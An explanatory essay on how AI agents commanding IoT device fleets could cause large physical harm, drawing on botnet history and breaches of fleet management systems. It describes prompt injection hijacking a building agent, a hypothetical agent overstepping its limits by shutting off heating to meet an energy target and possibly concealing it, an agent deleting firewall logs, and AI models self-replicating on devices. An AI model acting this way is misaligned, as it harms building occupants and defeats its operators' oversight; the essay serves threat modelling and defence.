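# AI agents in command of device fleets: the threat model and what IoT botnets teach about it

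## Device fleets, who commands them, and the argument for concern

A device fleet is a large group of connected machines that accept commands from a common source. Examples include the electricity meters of one utility, the rental scooters in a city, and all the robot vacuum cleaners of one brand. The common source used to be a person at a console or a program with fixed rules. Companies have begun to use AI agents in this role too, which creates a safety problem. If an outsider takes over the agent, or the agent pursues the wrong goal or makes a mistake, thousands of machines may act on the same bad command at once. There is little direct experience of this, but criminals have run fleets of other people's cameras and routers for a decade without any AI, so there is plenty of experience with the misuse of large fleets.

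### The basic terms

An *endpoint* is a single connected device, such as a doorbell camera. Everyday objects with a network connection are usually called the Internet of Things (IoT). To count as an *IoT device* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a device needs only one sensor or actuator and one network interface, such as Wi-Fi. An *actuator* is the part of a device that NIST describes as "capable of changing something in the physical world". A washing machine's actuators are its motor, water valve and heating element. A doorbell camera has almost no actuators, which limits what even a million of them could do to the world outside the network.

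*Command authority* is the technical ability to make a device act, regardless of who legally owns it. If a parent buys a boiler but only their teenager knows the password to the heating app, the teenager has command authority over the boiler. Whoever commands a fleet usually does so through a *management system*, the maker's or operator's own service for configuring, updating and commanding the devices. For example, a phone maker might use one to install a new software version overnight on every phone of a certain model. A *botnet* is a fleet that somebody assembles by infecting devices without their owners' consent. Thousands of infected home routers, for example, can flood a stranger's website with traffic while still serving their households.

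An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes such a system as a generative model plus software that gives it tools "to take a range of discretionary actions", and lists machinery and IoT devices among the things it may interact with. A household assistant fits this description if it is told that the family comes home on Friday and then checks the calendar, turns up the heating and unlocks the door for the cleaner.

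The last term, *blast radius*, means the number of devices, and the amount of harm, that one compromised authority or bad command can reach. A light switch has a blast radius of one room, while the main breaker's covers the whole building. Engineers at Google, writing about resilient system design, compare controlling blast radius to dividing a ship into compartments so that it stays afloat when holed, and they want the barriers to hold against both attackers and accidents. An agent's blast radius depends mainly on what the operator lets it access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, states, "Privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce."

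### Infecting devices, or gaining the authority they already obey

An attacker can take command of 10,000 cameras by infecting them one at a time. Finding a flaw and writing software to exploit it takes a fixed amount of work, *F*. Each camera then adds a little more work, *c*, because the software has to find the camera, reach it through whatever network it sits behind, and keep control of it when the owner restarts or updates it. The total work for *N* devices is *F* + *cN*.

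In *Class Breaks* (2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier explained why *c* can be so small. He defined a class break as a flaw that breaks a whole class of systems and not just one. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and opening one door doesn't help with the next. An attacker who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make one card that opens every room, and can pass the method on to people with no skill. The attacker still has to walk to each door, unless the locks are connected to the internet. Mirai, the botnet that made this threat famous in 2016, infected over 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025).

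So *c* is small but not zero. Each infection is a separate attempt that can fail, a device without the flaw can't be infected through it, and growth takes time, during which somebody may notice.

The alternative is to gain command of the single management system that already controls the cameras. Call the effort this takes *G*. After that, an intruder can command each additional camera with almost no extra effort, up to the size of the fleet, because the maker has already connected every device and set it to accept the system's commands. The attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the individual camera, so a fully updated camera is as exposed as a neglected one. A weakness in DJI's online service for its robot vacuum cleaners exposed a fleet in this way.

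Gaining authority over a fleet has limits that infecting devices does not. The authority covers only that fleet, since one maker's credentials don't work on another's products, whereas Mirai infected routers, air-quality monitors and cameras indiscriminately. The rightful operator may also be able to shut the intruder out at a single point, while a botnet's victims have to clean up device by device. But within the fleet, an attack tends to affect every device or none. Schneier borrowed a distinction from insurance between burglaries and house fires, which strike a few homes a year, and floods, which strike everyone in the neighbourhood or no one. Engineers speak of a *common-cause failure* when one fault or command affects many devices because they share something, and a shared management system is about as large a common cause as a fleet can have. That system is also an obvious target. Google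 gives each of its locations a separate copy of the system that certifies computing jobs, partly because a single copy for the whole company would be so valuable to an attacker.

An AI agent changes the second calculation. The operator gives it authority on purpose, so *G* is zero for the agent, and an outsider who wants the fleet may only need to take over the agent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, told NIST in its comments that agents commonly hold broad, long-lived credentials, so whoever compromises the agent compromises every account it can use. If one of those accounts is the login to a management system, taking over 10,000 devices takes no more effort than misleading one piece of software.

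### Hijacked, misaligned or mistaken

Suppose a building operator has 10,000 thermostats in forty office blocks, and an AI agent sets them through the operator's management system. The example is invented, but real products are close to it. In October 2026 Honeywell Technologies introduced Forge Cognition. *AI platform for facility operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) reported that the product's AI agents can autonomously coordinate actions across a site's existing systems. Nvidia's Voyager campus is piloting it. Honeywell's chief technology officer says humans will run it for now (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*). The number of thermostats is also plausible, since a single large building's management system can have tens of thousands of points, each a reading or setting that the system handles (Climate Control News,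 2026, *Adding AI layer to BMS*).

On a Friday evening in January, with a hard frost on the way, the agent sends a command to turn off the heating in all zones until Monday. The command could have three quite different explanations.

- The agent is *hijacked*, meaning that an outsider has caused it to serve the outsider's ends. A maintenance request that seems to come from a tenant contains text that the agent should treat as data and instead obeys as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
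- The agent is *misaligned*: it acts against its principals' intentions with no outsider involved. (Its principals are the people or organisation it works for.) The operator told it to cut the January energy bill by a fifth, and with one weekend left it takes the only step that still meets the target, knowing that the operator wants the buildings above freezing.
- The agent is *mistaken*. The operator asked it to shut off the heating in one block that stands empty for renovation, and it picked the group that contains all forty.

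In all three cases, the thermostats receive the same command from the same management system under the same valid credentials, and the pipes freeze. Nothing in the command indicates the motive, and at first the log won't help much either. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case in which an intruder works through a trusted purchasing agent, and the records look legitimate because the agent did take the actions.

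These categories follow published ones only roughly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misalignment from mistakes by whether the system knows it is causing harm that its developer did not intend. An agent running a power grid makes a mistake, for example, if it overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper's misuse category covers users who deliberately ask for harm, which is not quite the same as hijacking, where the instruction comes from somebody with no right to give one. NIST puts attacks on the model in one class, deliberately planted backdoors in another, and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models in a third, which therefore includes both misalignment and error. Real cases will fit more than one category. In one scenario from the Australian Signals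 Directorate, a malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to patch every endpoint and delete the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The case is hard to classify because the employee belongs to the company but lacks the authority that the agent holds.

Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. But by severe harm they mean harm to humanity at large, which would not include forty blocks of burst pipes. Testing also depends on a system behaving consistently. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that the same agent frequently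 produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Most agents also could not tell the tasks they would get right from those they would get wrong. Newer models may do better, but the trend analysis, which covers models released up to late 2025, found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

The three cases differ after the first command. A hijacker can wait for the coldest night and try again when the operator restores the heating; as Schneier observed, attackers, unlike floods, adapt to the defences people build. A misaligned agent might conceal what it did. A mistaken one will probably turn the heating back on when told to, if somebody notices in time. The cause therefore matters a good deal for prevention at the agent, where a filter against prompt injection does nothing about a misread request. It matters much less at the thermostat, where a built-in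 minimum temperature protects the pipes in all three cases.

### The argument in five premises

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI agents working as a swarm might, within six to twelve months, seize the whole internet and hold it as one lasting botnet. Several security professionals objected, as reported by Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea far-fetched and said that anybody can invent such plots "if you don't have to show your predicates". That is a fair demand. The case for concern about device fleets is narrower than Amodei's warning, and it breaks down into steps that people can check one by one:

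1. One authority can command many devices.
2. AI agents hold such authority, or can gain it.
3. An agent in that position may act against its principals, whether through hijacking, misalignment or error.
4. The combined physical effect of many devices can far exceed what one device can do.
5. The effect can land before people can stop it or undo it.

The concern is that an AI agent commanding a device fleet can do far more physical harm than any single device could, and that people may find out too late to prevent it.

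All five premises are empirical, and only the step from them to the conclusion is a matter of logic. Each premise is that something *can* or *may* happen, which one good example is enough to establish, so the conclusion is about whether something is possible, not how often it happens. The premises must also all be true of the same fleet. It is not enough for a botnet of cameras to satisfy the first and a set of electric heaters the fourth. Thermostats with a frost limit that no remote command can override would fail premise 4 for burst pipes, however badly the agent behaved.

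Premise 1 nearly follows from the definition of a fleet. The open question is how large fleets get, and their size does have limits. Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, told Sabin that the internet runs across such disparate networks and technologies that a single takeover is hard to picture. The same variety keeps one maker's management system from reaching everyone's devices.

Premise 4 is partly arithmetic. If each of the 10,000 thermostats controls 2 kilowatts of electric heating, about the draw of a kettle, one command can add 20 megawatts of demand at once. Normally the heaters would cycle on and off at different times, keeping total demand fairly smooth. Whether an extra 20 megawatts causes a problem depends on the grid. Premise 5 compares how long the command takes to do damage with how long people take to notice, decide and reverse it. An operator can switch off surplus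 heating in seconds, but a pipe that bursts after the heating is shut off has to be repaired.

The record of botnets is directly relevant to premises 1, 4 and 5 because it shows how many devices one operator has controlled, what those devices did together, and how long it took to stop them. It also applies to AI operators, since an infected camera behaves the same whether a person or an AI model gave the order. The evidence for premise 4 is incomplete because botnets have mostly combined network traffic, so claims about combining heat, motion or electrical load need separate evidence.

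The same record is only indirect evidence for premises 2 and 3. People ran those botnets, so it can't establish that AI agents gain command of fleets or that they misbehave once they have it. It does show that badly secured devices exist in huge numbers, and that some people want to command them and would have a reason to hijack an agent that already does. Direct evidence for premise 3 has to come from tests of agents and incidents involving them.

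Half of premise 2 is contested, but the other half, that operators give agents authority over devices, is easy to check by looking at what they install. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) already describes three arrangements: an agent in the cloud that commands devices through the makers' online services, several agents on local hardware, and a mixture of the two. The cloud arrangement allows every command to be checked at a single central point, but an attacker could capture that point.

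It is much less clear whether agents could seize devices that nobody gave them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out to Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep running, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power that somebody has to pay for and a commercial provider can cut off. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". That constraint may be weakening. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* that Anthropic's own security testers found that cheap TV boxes can run capable AI models, and warned that small models may soon spread across such devices by themselves. Lee's objection barely applies to the building operator's agent, which already has the login and needs only enough computing power to send one command.

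## Fleets built by infecting devices one at a time

Premise 1, that one authority can command many devices, is easiest to check against botnets because researchers have been counting them for years. Mirai is still the best-measured botnet.

### Mirai and the attack on Dyn

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked the malware for seven months with several independent instruments. The main one was a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses with no ordinary machines behind them. Traffic to these addresses therefore comes mostly from software that tries addresses at random, which is how Mirai found new devices. A programming shortcut by Mirai's author left a recognisable mark on every probe the malware sent. The researchers found this mark on 116.2 billion packets reaching the telescope, when about 86 would have carried it by chance.

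They also set out decoys that imitated badly secured devices. The decoys and a public malware archive yielded 1,028 samples of the software. Akamai, which carries and protects web traffic, ran a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the orders it received. Companies that had been attacked supplied the addresses the attacks came from.

Mirai's probes came from 55.4 million addresses, but that doesn't show how many devices were infected, because home internet connections change address often and one camera can appear many times. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore tracked how many devices were scanning at the start of each hour. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. It held 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016, peaked briefly at 600,000 in late November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

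Manufacturers had shipped cameras, video recorders and routers with the same username and password on every unit, a practice that the UK and some other countries have since outlawed. Mirai carried a list of 62 such pairs and tried a few on each device it found to log in. A shared factory password is a class break in Schneier's sense, since anyone who learns it for one camera has it for the whole product line. As a result, which devices made up the botnet depended heavily on the design decisions of a few large manufacturers.

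An attack on 25 September is better evidence for premise 1 than the peak of 600,000 devices, because several rival operators were sharing those devices by November. For one minute, a flood of web requests hit Krebs on Security, the site of the journalist Brian Krebs. This was a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. Google, which was protecting the site by then, logged 158,839 attacking addresses, and 96% of them matched devices that the telescope had recorded scanning for Mirai. Few devices change address within a minute, and nobody outside the original group had the source code yet, so one operator, or one small group, made about 150,000 devices act at once.

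The best-known attack came four weeks later. Its target was Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. On 21 October 2016, between 11:07 and 16:55 UTC, a Mirai botnet received 23 commands to attack Dyn's systems. Most of the first 21 attacks lasted about 25 seconds, and the last two lasted one hour and five hours. Users had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter, even though the attacks did not target those companies' own servers, because all five relied on Dyn to direct browsers to their sites.

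Antonakakis and colleagues think the outage may have been an accident. The Dyn addresses under attack were the ones that handled names for Sony's PlayStation network, some commands hit Dyn and PlayStation together, and the same botnet was attacking Xbox and other gaming servers that day. The attacker was probably after games and took down everybody else who used Dyn along the way. If so, the blast radius depended less on the number of cameras and routers than on how many companies had a supplier in common. (About 71% of the addresses that attacked Dyn matched Mirai devices, so other machines may have joined in.)

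Between the two attacks, on 30 September, somebody published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum. The researchers later found 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators. By mid-October, the original botnet had lost ground to newer ones. One of these carried out the Dyn attack, and its samples showed no sign of further development, so its operator may not have needed much programming skill. Copies kept multiplying, and *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) sorted a collection of more than 32,000 samples.

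The release of Mirai's source code increased the number of operators but not the number of devices. When Mirai infected a camera, it shut down any competing malware it found there, including other versions of Mirai. Operators also attacked each other's control servers. Of the 484 control servers in the study, 47 came under Mirai attack.

### Why infections rise fast and then level off

Suppose that a piece of malware can get into *P* devices in total and currently holds *I* of them. While nearly the whole pool is free, each infected device infects *a* new ones per hour. As the pool fills up, more of the devices it finds are already taken, so the rate falls in proportion to the free share, 1 − *I*/*P*. Meanwhile a fraction *b* of the infections disappears every hour, because owners restart their devices or rival malware moves in. The net growth per hour is then

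*aI*(1 − *I*/*P*) − *bI*

At first *I* is tiny compared with *P*, so infections grow exponentially at the rate *a* − *b*. Growth stops when the gains equal the losses, at *I* = *P*(1 − *b*/*a*). If *b* is larger than *a*, the outbreak dies out. Epidemiologists use the same equation for diseases that leave no immunity. The equation suits Mirai because restarting a device removed the infection but left the factory password in place, so the device could be reinfected within hours or minutes.

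Mirai initially doubled in size about every 75 minutes, which makes *a* − *b* roughly 0.55 per hour. If every device restarted once a day, *b* would be about 0.04, and the botnet would level off at 93% of the pool. To limit it to half the pool, devices would have to restart about every three hours. Restarts therefore do little against malware that spreads this fast, and the size of the pool matters much more.

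The early growth rate is also a poor predictor of the eventual size. If the 11,000 devices from the first ten minutes had kept doubling every 75 minutes, there would have been more than 600 million after 20 hours. The actual figure was 64,500, which growth at the initial pace would have reached in a little over three hours.

If the equation's values had stayed fixed, Mirai would have filled its pool within a day or so and stayed there, but it took until September to pass 200,000 devices. One reason is that people kept changing the values. The operators added passwords to the list during August and September, and each addition could enlarge *P*. In late November a new variant exploited a flaw in the remote-management service of home routers, many of them in Europe, and the total jumped to 600,000. Deutsche Telekom's customers lost service, but the company quickly shrank the pool by updating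 its routers automatically.

Other network operators probably acted too. Telefónica Colombia had more infected devices than any other network in September 2016, but 98.5% fewer by the following February.

Rival malware raises *b* by removing any malware already on the device, and it lowers *P* for everyone else if it then closes the way in. So a pool of several hundred thousand vulnerable devices doesn't necessarily give one person a fleet of that size.

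### Floods for hire, sabotage and spying

Most Mirai operators seem to have been running a business. Akamai's program recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, including Minecraft servers, a Liberian phone company, an Italian politician's website and a Russian cooking blog. Antonakakis and colleagues compare the pattern to that of "booter" services, which sell denial-of-service attacks to anyone who pays. Someone selling attacks needs the infected cameras to keep working and their owners not to notice the infection.

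BrickerBot, which the security company Radware described in April 2017, attacked the same sort of badly secured devices and disabled them, often permanently, by corrupting their storage and cutting their network connections. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, presented this as a public service that took insecure devices off the internet before botnets could use them, and later claimed to have disabled more than 10 million. Nobody has confirmed that number, and Janit0r had a reason to inflate it.

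In the equation, destroying a device permanently removes it from both *P* and *I*. Because a destroyed device can't infect others, malware that destroys devices as it spreads can't grow the way Mirai did. Someone who wants to destroy a very large number at once has to build the fleet first, keep it quiet, and give the order later.

Hajime appeared in October 2016. It infected devices in much the same way as Mirai, then blocked the routes that Mirai used. Its author left a message on the devices claiming to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. Kaspersky, another security company, counted nearly 300,000 infected hosts in April 2017 and had seen no attack from them. Restarting a device removed both the malware and the protection. The author could also send new software to every device at any time, over a peer-to-peer network with no central server for the police to seize. Whatever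 the author intended, a stranger controlled the owners' devices, and someone with worse intentions could have taken control by stealing the author's keys.

VPNFilter was a state operation, which the US and UK governments have attributed to Russian military intelligence. In May 2018 Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reported that the malware had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in at least 54 countries. It could steal website passwords from passing traffic and watch for a protocol that industrial control equipment uses. One of its commands disabled a router by overwriting part of its software. Talos published before finishing its analysis because infections in Ukraine were rising sharply and it feared an attack there.

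One component of VPNFilter survived a restart, which was unusual at the time, and could then download the spying and destructive components again. The FBI obtained a court order to seize a web domain that this component contacted, then asked owners worldwide to restart their routers. The restart wiped the spying and destructive components, and the surviving one contacted an address that the FBI controlled, which allowed investigators to locate the infected routers. No public record shows anyone using the destructive command across the fleet. VPNFilter still comes closer than Mirai to the scenario that worries people about AI agents, because one operator kept half a million devices in reserve with the means to disable them together.

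In October 2023, someone disabled more than 600,000 home and small-office routers at a single US internet provider over 72 hours. *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024), by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, reports that the routers never recovered and had to be replaced. About 49% of the provider's modems disappeared from internet scans. The researchers found a common type of remote-control malware on the devices but could not identify the culprit or a motive. They suspected that the attacker used weak passwords or an exposed administration interface, so it is unclear how far the devices were infected one at a time. Much of the provider's territory was rural, and the researchers noted that people there may have lost access to emergency services and that farmers may have lost remote monitoring of their crops during harvest.

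This is the strongest case for premise 5 among these botnets. An operator can filter a flood or wait for it to end, but no command could restore those routers.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

The fleets have since grown several times larger. Aisuru emerged in late 2024 and was launching record floods by mid-2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Yoachimik and Pacheco, in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimate that it had infected one to four million hosts. The wide range shows how rough such counts still are. By October 2025 Aisuru's operators had used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could reach devices hidden from the internet behind a home firewall.

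Kimwolf had in effect found a new *P*. It took over more than two million unofficial Android TV boxes within weeks, according to the security firm Synthient, and CyberScoop reported that no other botnet had used them before. Synthient published the weakness on 2 January 2026, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several newer botnets copied the method and began competing for the same boxes.

The largest publicly disclosed flood still appears to be the one that Security Affairs' *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* linked to Aisuru and Kimwolf. It peaked at 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the peak of the largest Mirai attack on Brian Krebs's site. If a million devices took part, each had to send only about 31 megabits per second, which a home fibre connection can manage. The attack lasted 35 seconds, and automatic filters stopped it. Cloudflare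 (2026), which filters attack traffic for a large share of the world's websites, says in its report on the first half of 2026 that such attacks are over before an alert reaches a human analyst. The disruption afterwards can take hours or days to clear.

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the US Justice Department's release *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four had infected more than three million devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States. The operators sold access to other criminals. Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, Kimwolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000. US investigators seized domains and servers, while Canadian and German police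 targeted the people they suspected of running the botnets.

Those people may have been few and young. Krebs on Security had identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator of Kimwolf, and its sources named a 15-year-old in Germany as the other prime suspect. Police arrested a Canadian in May. If the allegations and Synthient's count are about right, a very small group commanded some two million devices. That supports premise 1 at more than ten times the scale of the Mirai attack on 25 September 2016.

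The seizures cut communication with the devices but did not repair them. *P* in the equation stays the same, so some regrowth was to be expected. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* tracked one of the four botnets, Aisuru, which had been receiving about 1,559 attack commands a day. On the day of the operation the number fell from 686 to zero, and Bitsight saw none for three weeks, though that may be partly because the researchers had lost sight of the new servers. The operators were trying to come back, since 123 new control addresses appeared in the week of 24 March. From mid-April the botnet averaged 521 commands a day, about a third of its earlier rate, with outages lasting several days.

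By July, Bitsight was no longer seeing new attack commands. The operators had switched to renting out infected devices as relays for other people's traffic, which is less conspicuous than flooding a target with traffic and gives the operators just as much control over the devices.

The effect on overall attacks is harder to judge. Cloudflare stopped 130 floods of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, right after the operation. It saw attackers shift in those months from botnet floods to reflection, in which they send small requests with a forged return address to other people's servers, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Reflection takes far fewer infected devices. In the third quarter the number of floods fell to 251, and Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the March operation may be part of the reason. Because the number had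 first risen sixfold, the later fall is weak evidence that the operation reduced attacks. New variants have also appeared, and traffic that Cloudflare classifies as Mirai peaked for the quarter in August 2026, ten years after the original outbreak.

Kimwolf's developers, or somebody using their code, have also made the next takedown harder. Even in 2025, blocking individual servers achieved little. When Black Lotus Labs cut off one control server that October, the botnet's domain moved to another address at the same hosting company (The Hacker News, 2026). CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a version, active since February 2026, that looks up its control server's address on the Ethereum blockchain. Thousands of computers hold copies of that record, so the police have no registrar to send a court order to. They can still arrest people, block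 the control servers and press manufacturers to fix the devices.

### What limited these fleets

Rivals and a finite pool of devices kept these fleets smaller than the number of insecure devices would suggest, and the variety of devices limited what the fleets could do. Mirai ran on cameras, recorders, routers and printers from dozens of makers, and Antonakakis and colleagues credit part of its success to behaviour simple enough to work on all of them. Those machines all have a processor and a network connection, so together they can send or relay traffic. Turning a camera's motor or heating a printer's drum would take separate code for each model, would work on only a fraction of the fleet, and would be hard to sell. A maker's management system doesn't have this problem, because the maker has already written the commands for its own devices.

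A sceptic could fairly say that this record shows ten years of crude, profitable nuisance and is poor evidence for a physical catastrophe. The Justice Department's figures support this. The four botnets had three million devices between them and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, and the losses mentioned in its release are tens of thousands of dollars for some victims. The sceptic is right about premise 4, which concerns combined physical effects, except where the harm consists of traffic or broken routers.

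The profit motive also explains much of the restraint. An operator who rents out cameras by the minute loses money by breaking them. Whoever ran BrickerBot and whoever destroyed the 600,000 routers did so because they had no further use for the devices, and neither needed more powerful access than an ordinary botnet operator has. So the record of past attacks is a better guide to what paying customers want than to what a fleet can do.

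Still, many hostile people have controlled large fleets since 2016 without causing a known physical disaster. This may be because it is hard to cause one with cameras and routers, or because few of them wanted to. Either explanation is somewhat reassuring about criminals who might hijack an AI agent, at least if they want money and the agent commands similar devices. But a lack of hostile intent is no reassurance about mistakes, since an agent could turn off the heating in the wrong forty buildings without meaning any harm.

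## Fleets commanded through their own management systems

The other way to take control of a fleet is through its management system, and outsiders have done this several times since 2021. These cases are a closer model for an AI agent than Mirai is, because an agent with the login to a management system would also send devices commands they are designed to accept.

Some of the outsiders took over an administrator's access, which the operator had intended to cover the whole fleet. Others were ordinary customers who found that the service let them reach every customer's devices.

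### Intruders with an administrator's access

The American company Viasat sells internet access in Europe through the KA-SAT satellite. In 2022 a contractor, Skylogic, managed the customers' modems from the ground. On 23 February, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, intruders broke into a management centre in Turin through its virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff log in remotely. They began trying to log in at about 5 p.m. and succeeded after several failed attempts, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* (2023), which covers a talk by Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca.

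Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says the intruders then used the management network "to execute legitimate, targeted management commands" on a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect to the network. Starting at about 04:15 UTC on 24 February, large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes. Colaluca put the total at 40,000 to 45,000.

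Staff were already dealing with another attack. Shortly after 03:00, some modems in Ukraine had begun flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. Engineers were forcing the flooding modems off the network, but new ones kept appearing, while the number of working modems slowly fell. Colaluca said the flooding also stopped people from bringing their modems back online.

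The commands did no damage to the modems' electronics, and a factory reset could fully restore them. But Viasat couldn't repair a modem remotely if it couldn't reach the network, and because Viasat sold through distributors, it seldom dealt with customers directly. Some modems did receive an update over the air. For the others, the quickest remedy was a new modem, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 to its distributors by the end of March. The intruders had in effect used the central connection to disable it, which is a good reason not to count on remote repair after a bad command.

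The loss also affected machines that Viasat didn't know depended on its network. The German manufacturer Enercon used KA-SAT to monitor 5,800 wind turbines. Enercon lost its remote link to the turbines, but they kept generating under their own controls, contrary to The Record's report that they malfunctioned. Polish wind and solar farms also kept generating when attackers cut their communications in December 2025. Colaluca said that a large wind farm had depended on the service "unbeknownst to us". An operator can know exactly how many modems a command will reach without knowing what is connected to them. An AI agent in charge of the same modems wouldn't know either unless somebody had recorded what each one was for.

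All the affected modems belonged to one consumer section of the network. Viasat directly managed the service for government users and aircraft on the same satellite, and that service continued.

Viasat's two accounts differ on some points. In its 2022 overview, Viasat blamed a badly configured VPN device and said there was no sign that the attackers used the normal process for distributing software. In 2023, Colaluca described a server that delivered software updates, and said the company still did not know how the intruders first got into the VPN. In both accounts, the modems executed commands from their own management network.

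An earlier case involved Verkada, a Californian company that sells security cameras its customers watch through an online service. In March 2021, Bloomberg reported that a small group of hackers had found the login to a Verkada administrator account exposed on the internet. The account gave them remote access to live video from about 150,000 cameras in places such as hospitals, schools, jails and a Tesla site. The hackers said they could also run their own software on the cameras, using a feature Verkada had built in. They took their findings to the press to show how widespread surveillance had become. They lost access after Bloomberg contacted Verkada, which disabled all its internal administrator accounts.

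The third case concerns office computers and phones, which have no motors or valves, but it shows what an ordinary management command can do. In March 2026, news outlets reported that an attacker had used the device-management console of Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, to erase the company's computers. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm that an attack on 11 March disrupted its Microsoft systems worldwide. A week later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), responded to the attack with advice on defending against intruders who misuse "legitimate endpoint management software". It recommended tighter settings for Microsoft Intune, a service IT departments use to configure company laptops and phones and to erase lost or stolen ones.

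Stryker's updates don't mention erased devices. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence*, based largely on court papers, says the hackers used Intune's own wipe feature. It also describes a Stryker employee at a Maryland hospital who struggled to work after losing a device to the wipe.

The number of devices is less certain. Handala, the group that claimed the attack, said it wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, and The Record repeats that figure as fact. *Stryker Cyberattack Has Impacted First Quarter Earnings* (2026), published by the medical privacy trade publication The HIPAA Journal, gives almost 80,000 Windows devices. The lower figure is easier to believe because Stryker has about 56,000 employees, though the two figures may not count the same things. The US Justice Department (2026) says Iran's intelligence ministry used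 Handala's website to claim credit for the attack.

The HIPAA Journal reports that the intruders took over one administrator's account and used it to create another with authority over everything. Investigators also found a malicious file that the intruders had used to run commands and hide their activity, so the intruders did not rely on Stryker's tools alone. Employees in the United States, Ireland, Costa Rica and Australia reported that their devices had been wiped in the middle of the night, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack*.

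Stryker's medical products kept working, but its factories and ordering system did not. Chief executive Kevin Lobo told investors that the company "couldn't make product for almost three weeks", as MarketBeat (2026) reported. Some patients waiting for made-to-measure implants had their operations postponed. Prosecutors said some Maryland hospitals temporarily cut their connections to Stryker as a precaution, and that clinicians had to fall back on radio and spoken descriptions. Sales grew by 2.6% in the quarter, according to Healthcare Dive, compared with at least 10% in every quarter of 2025. Stryker expects to recover most of the lost sales later in the year. It announced in early April that it was fully operational again.

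Following CISA's advice would have narrowed the intruders' reach. CISA recommends giving each administrative role only the permissions it needs for daily work, limiting both the actions it can take and the devices it can act on. It also recommends requiring a second administrator to approve drastic actions such as wiping devices. This safeguard works only if nobody can create their own approver.

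### One owner's key to everyone's devices

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, who works on AI strategy for a holiday-rental company, wanted to use a PlayStation controller to steer his Romo, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese drone maker DJI. An AI coding assistant helped him work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. When he used his robot's token, a piece of data that identifies a customer to the servers, they treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He did not have to take over an administrator's account (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

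Azdoufal demonstrated this live to a journalist, who described it in The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Within nine minutes, his laptop had listed 6,700 DJI devices and collected more than 100,000 messages from them. Every three seconds, each robot sent data such as which rooms it was cleaning and what obstacles it had met. DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, brought the total to more than 10,000 devices. When the journalist gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo, Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

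Azdoufal said he could also drive other people's robots and look through their cameras, and that he had tested this with a friend. The Verge could not repeat this on its own robot because DJI had already blocked it after warnings from both Azdoufal and The Verge. The demonstration therefore showed that he could read from thousands of devices, but the evidence that he could drive them is his account and the test with a friend.

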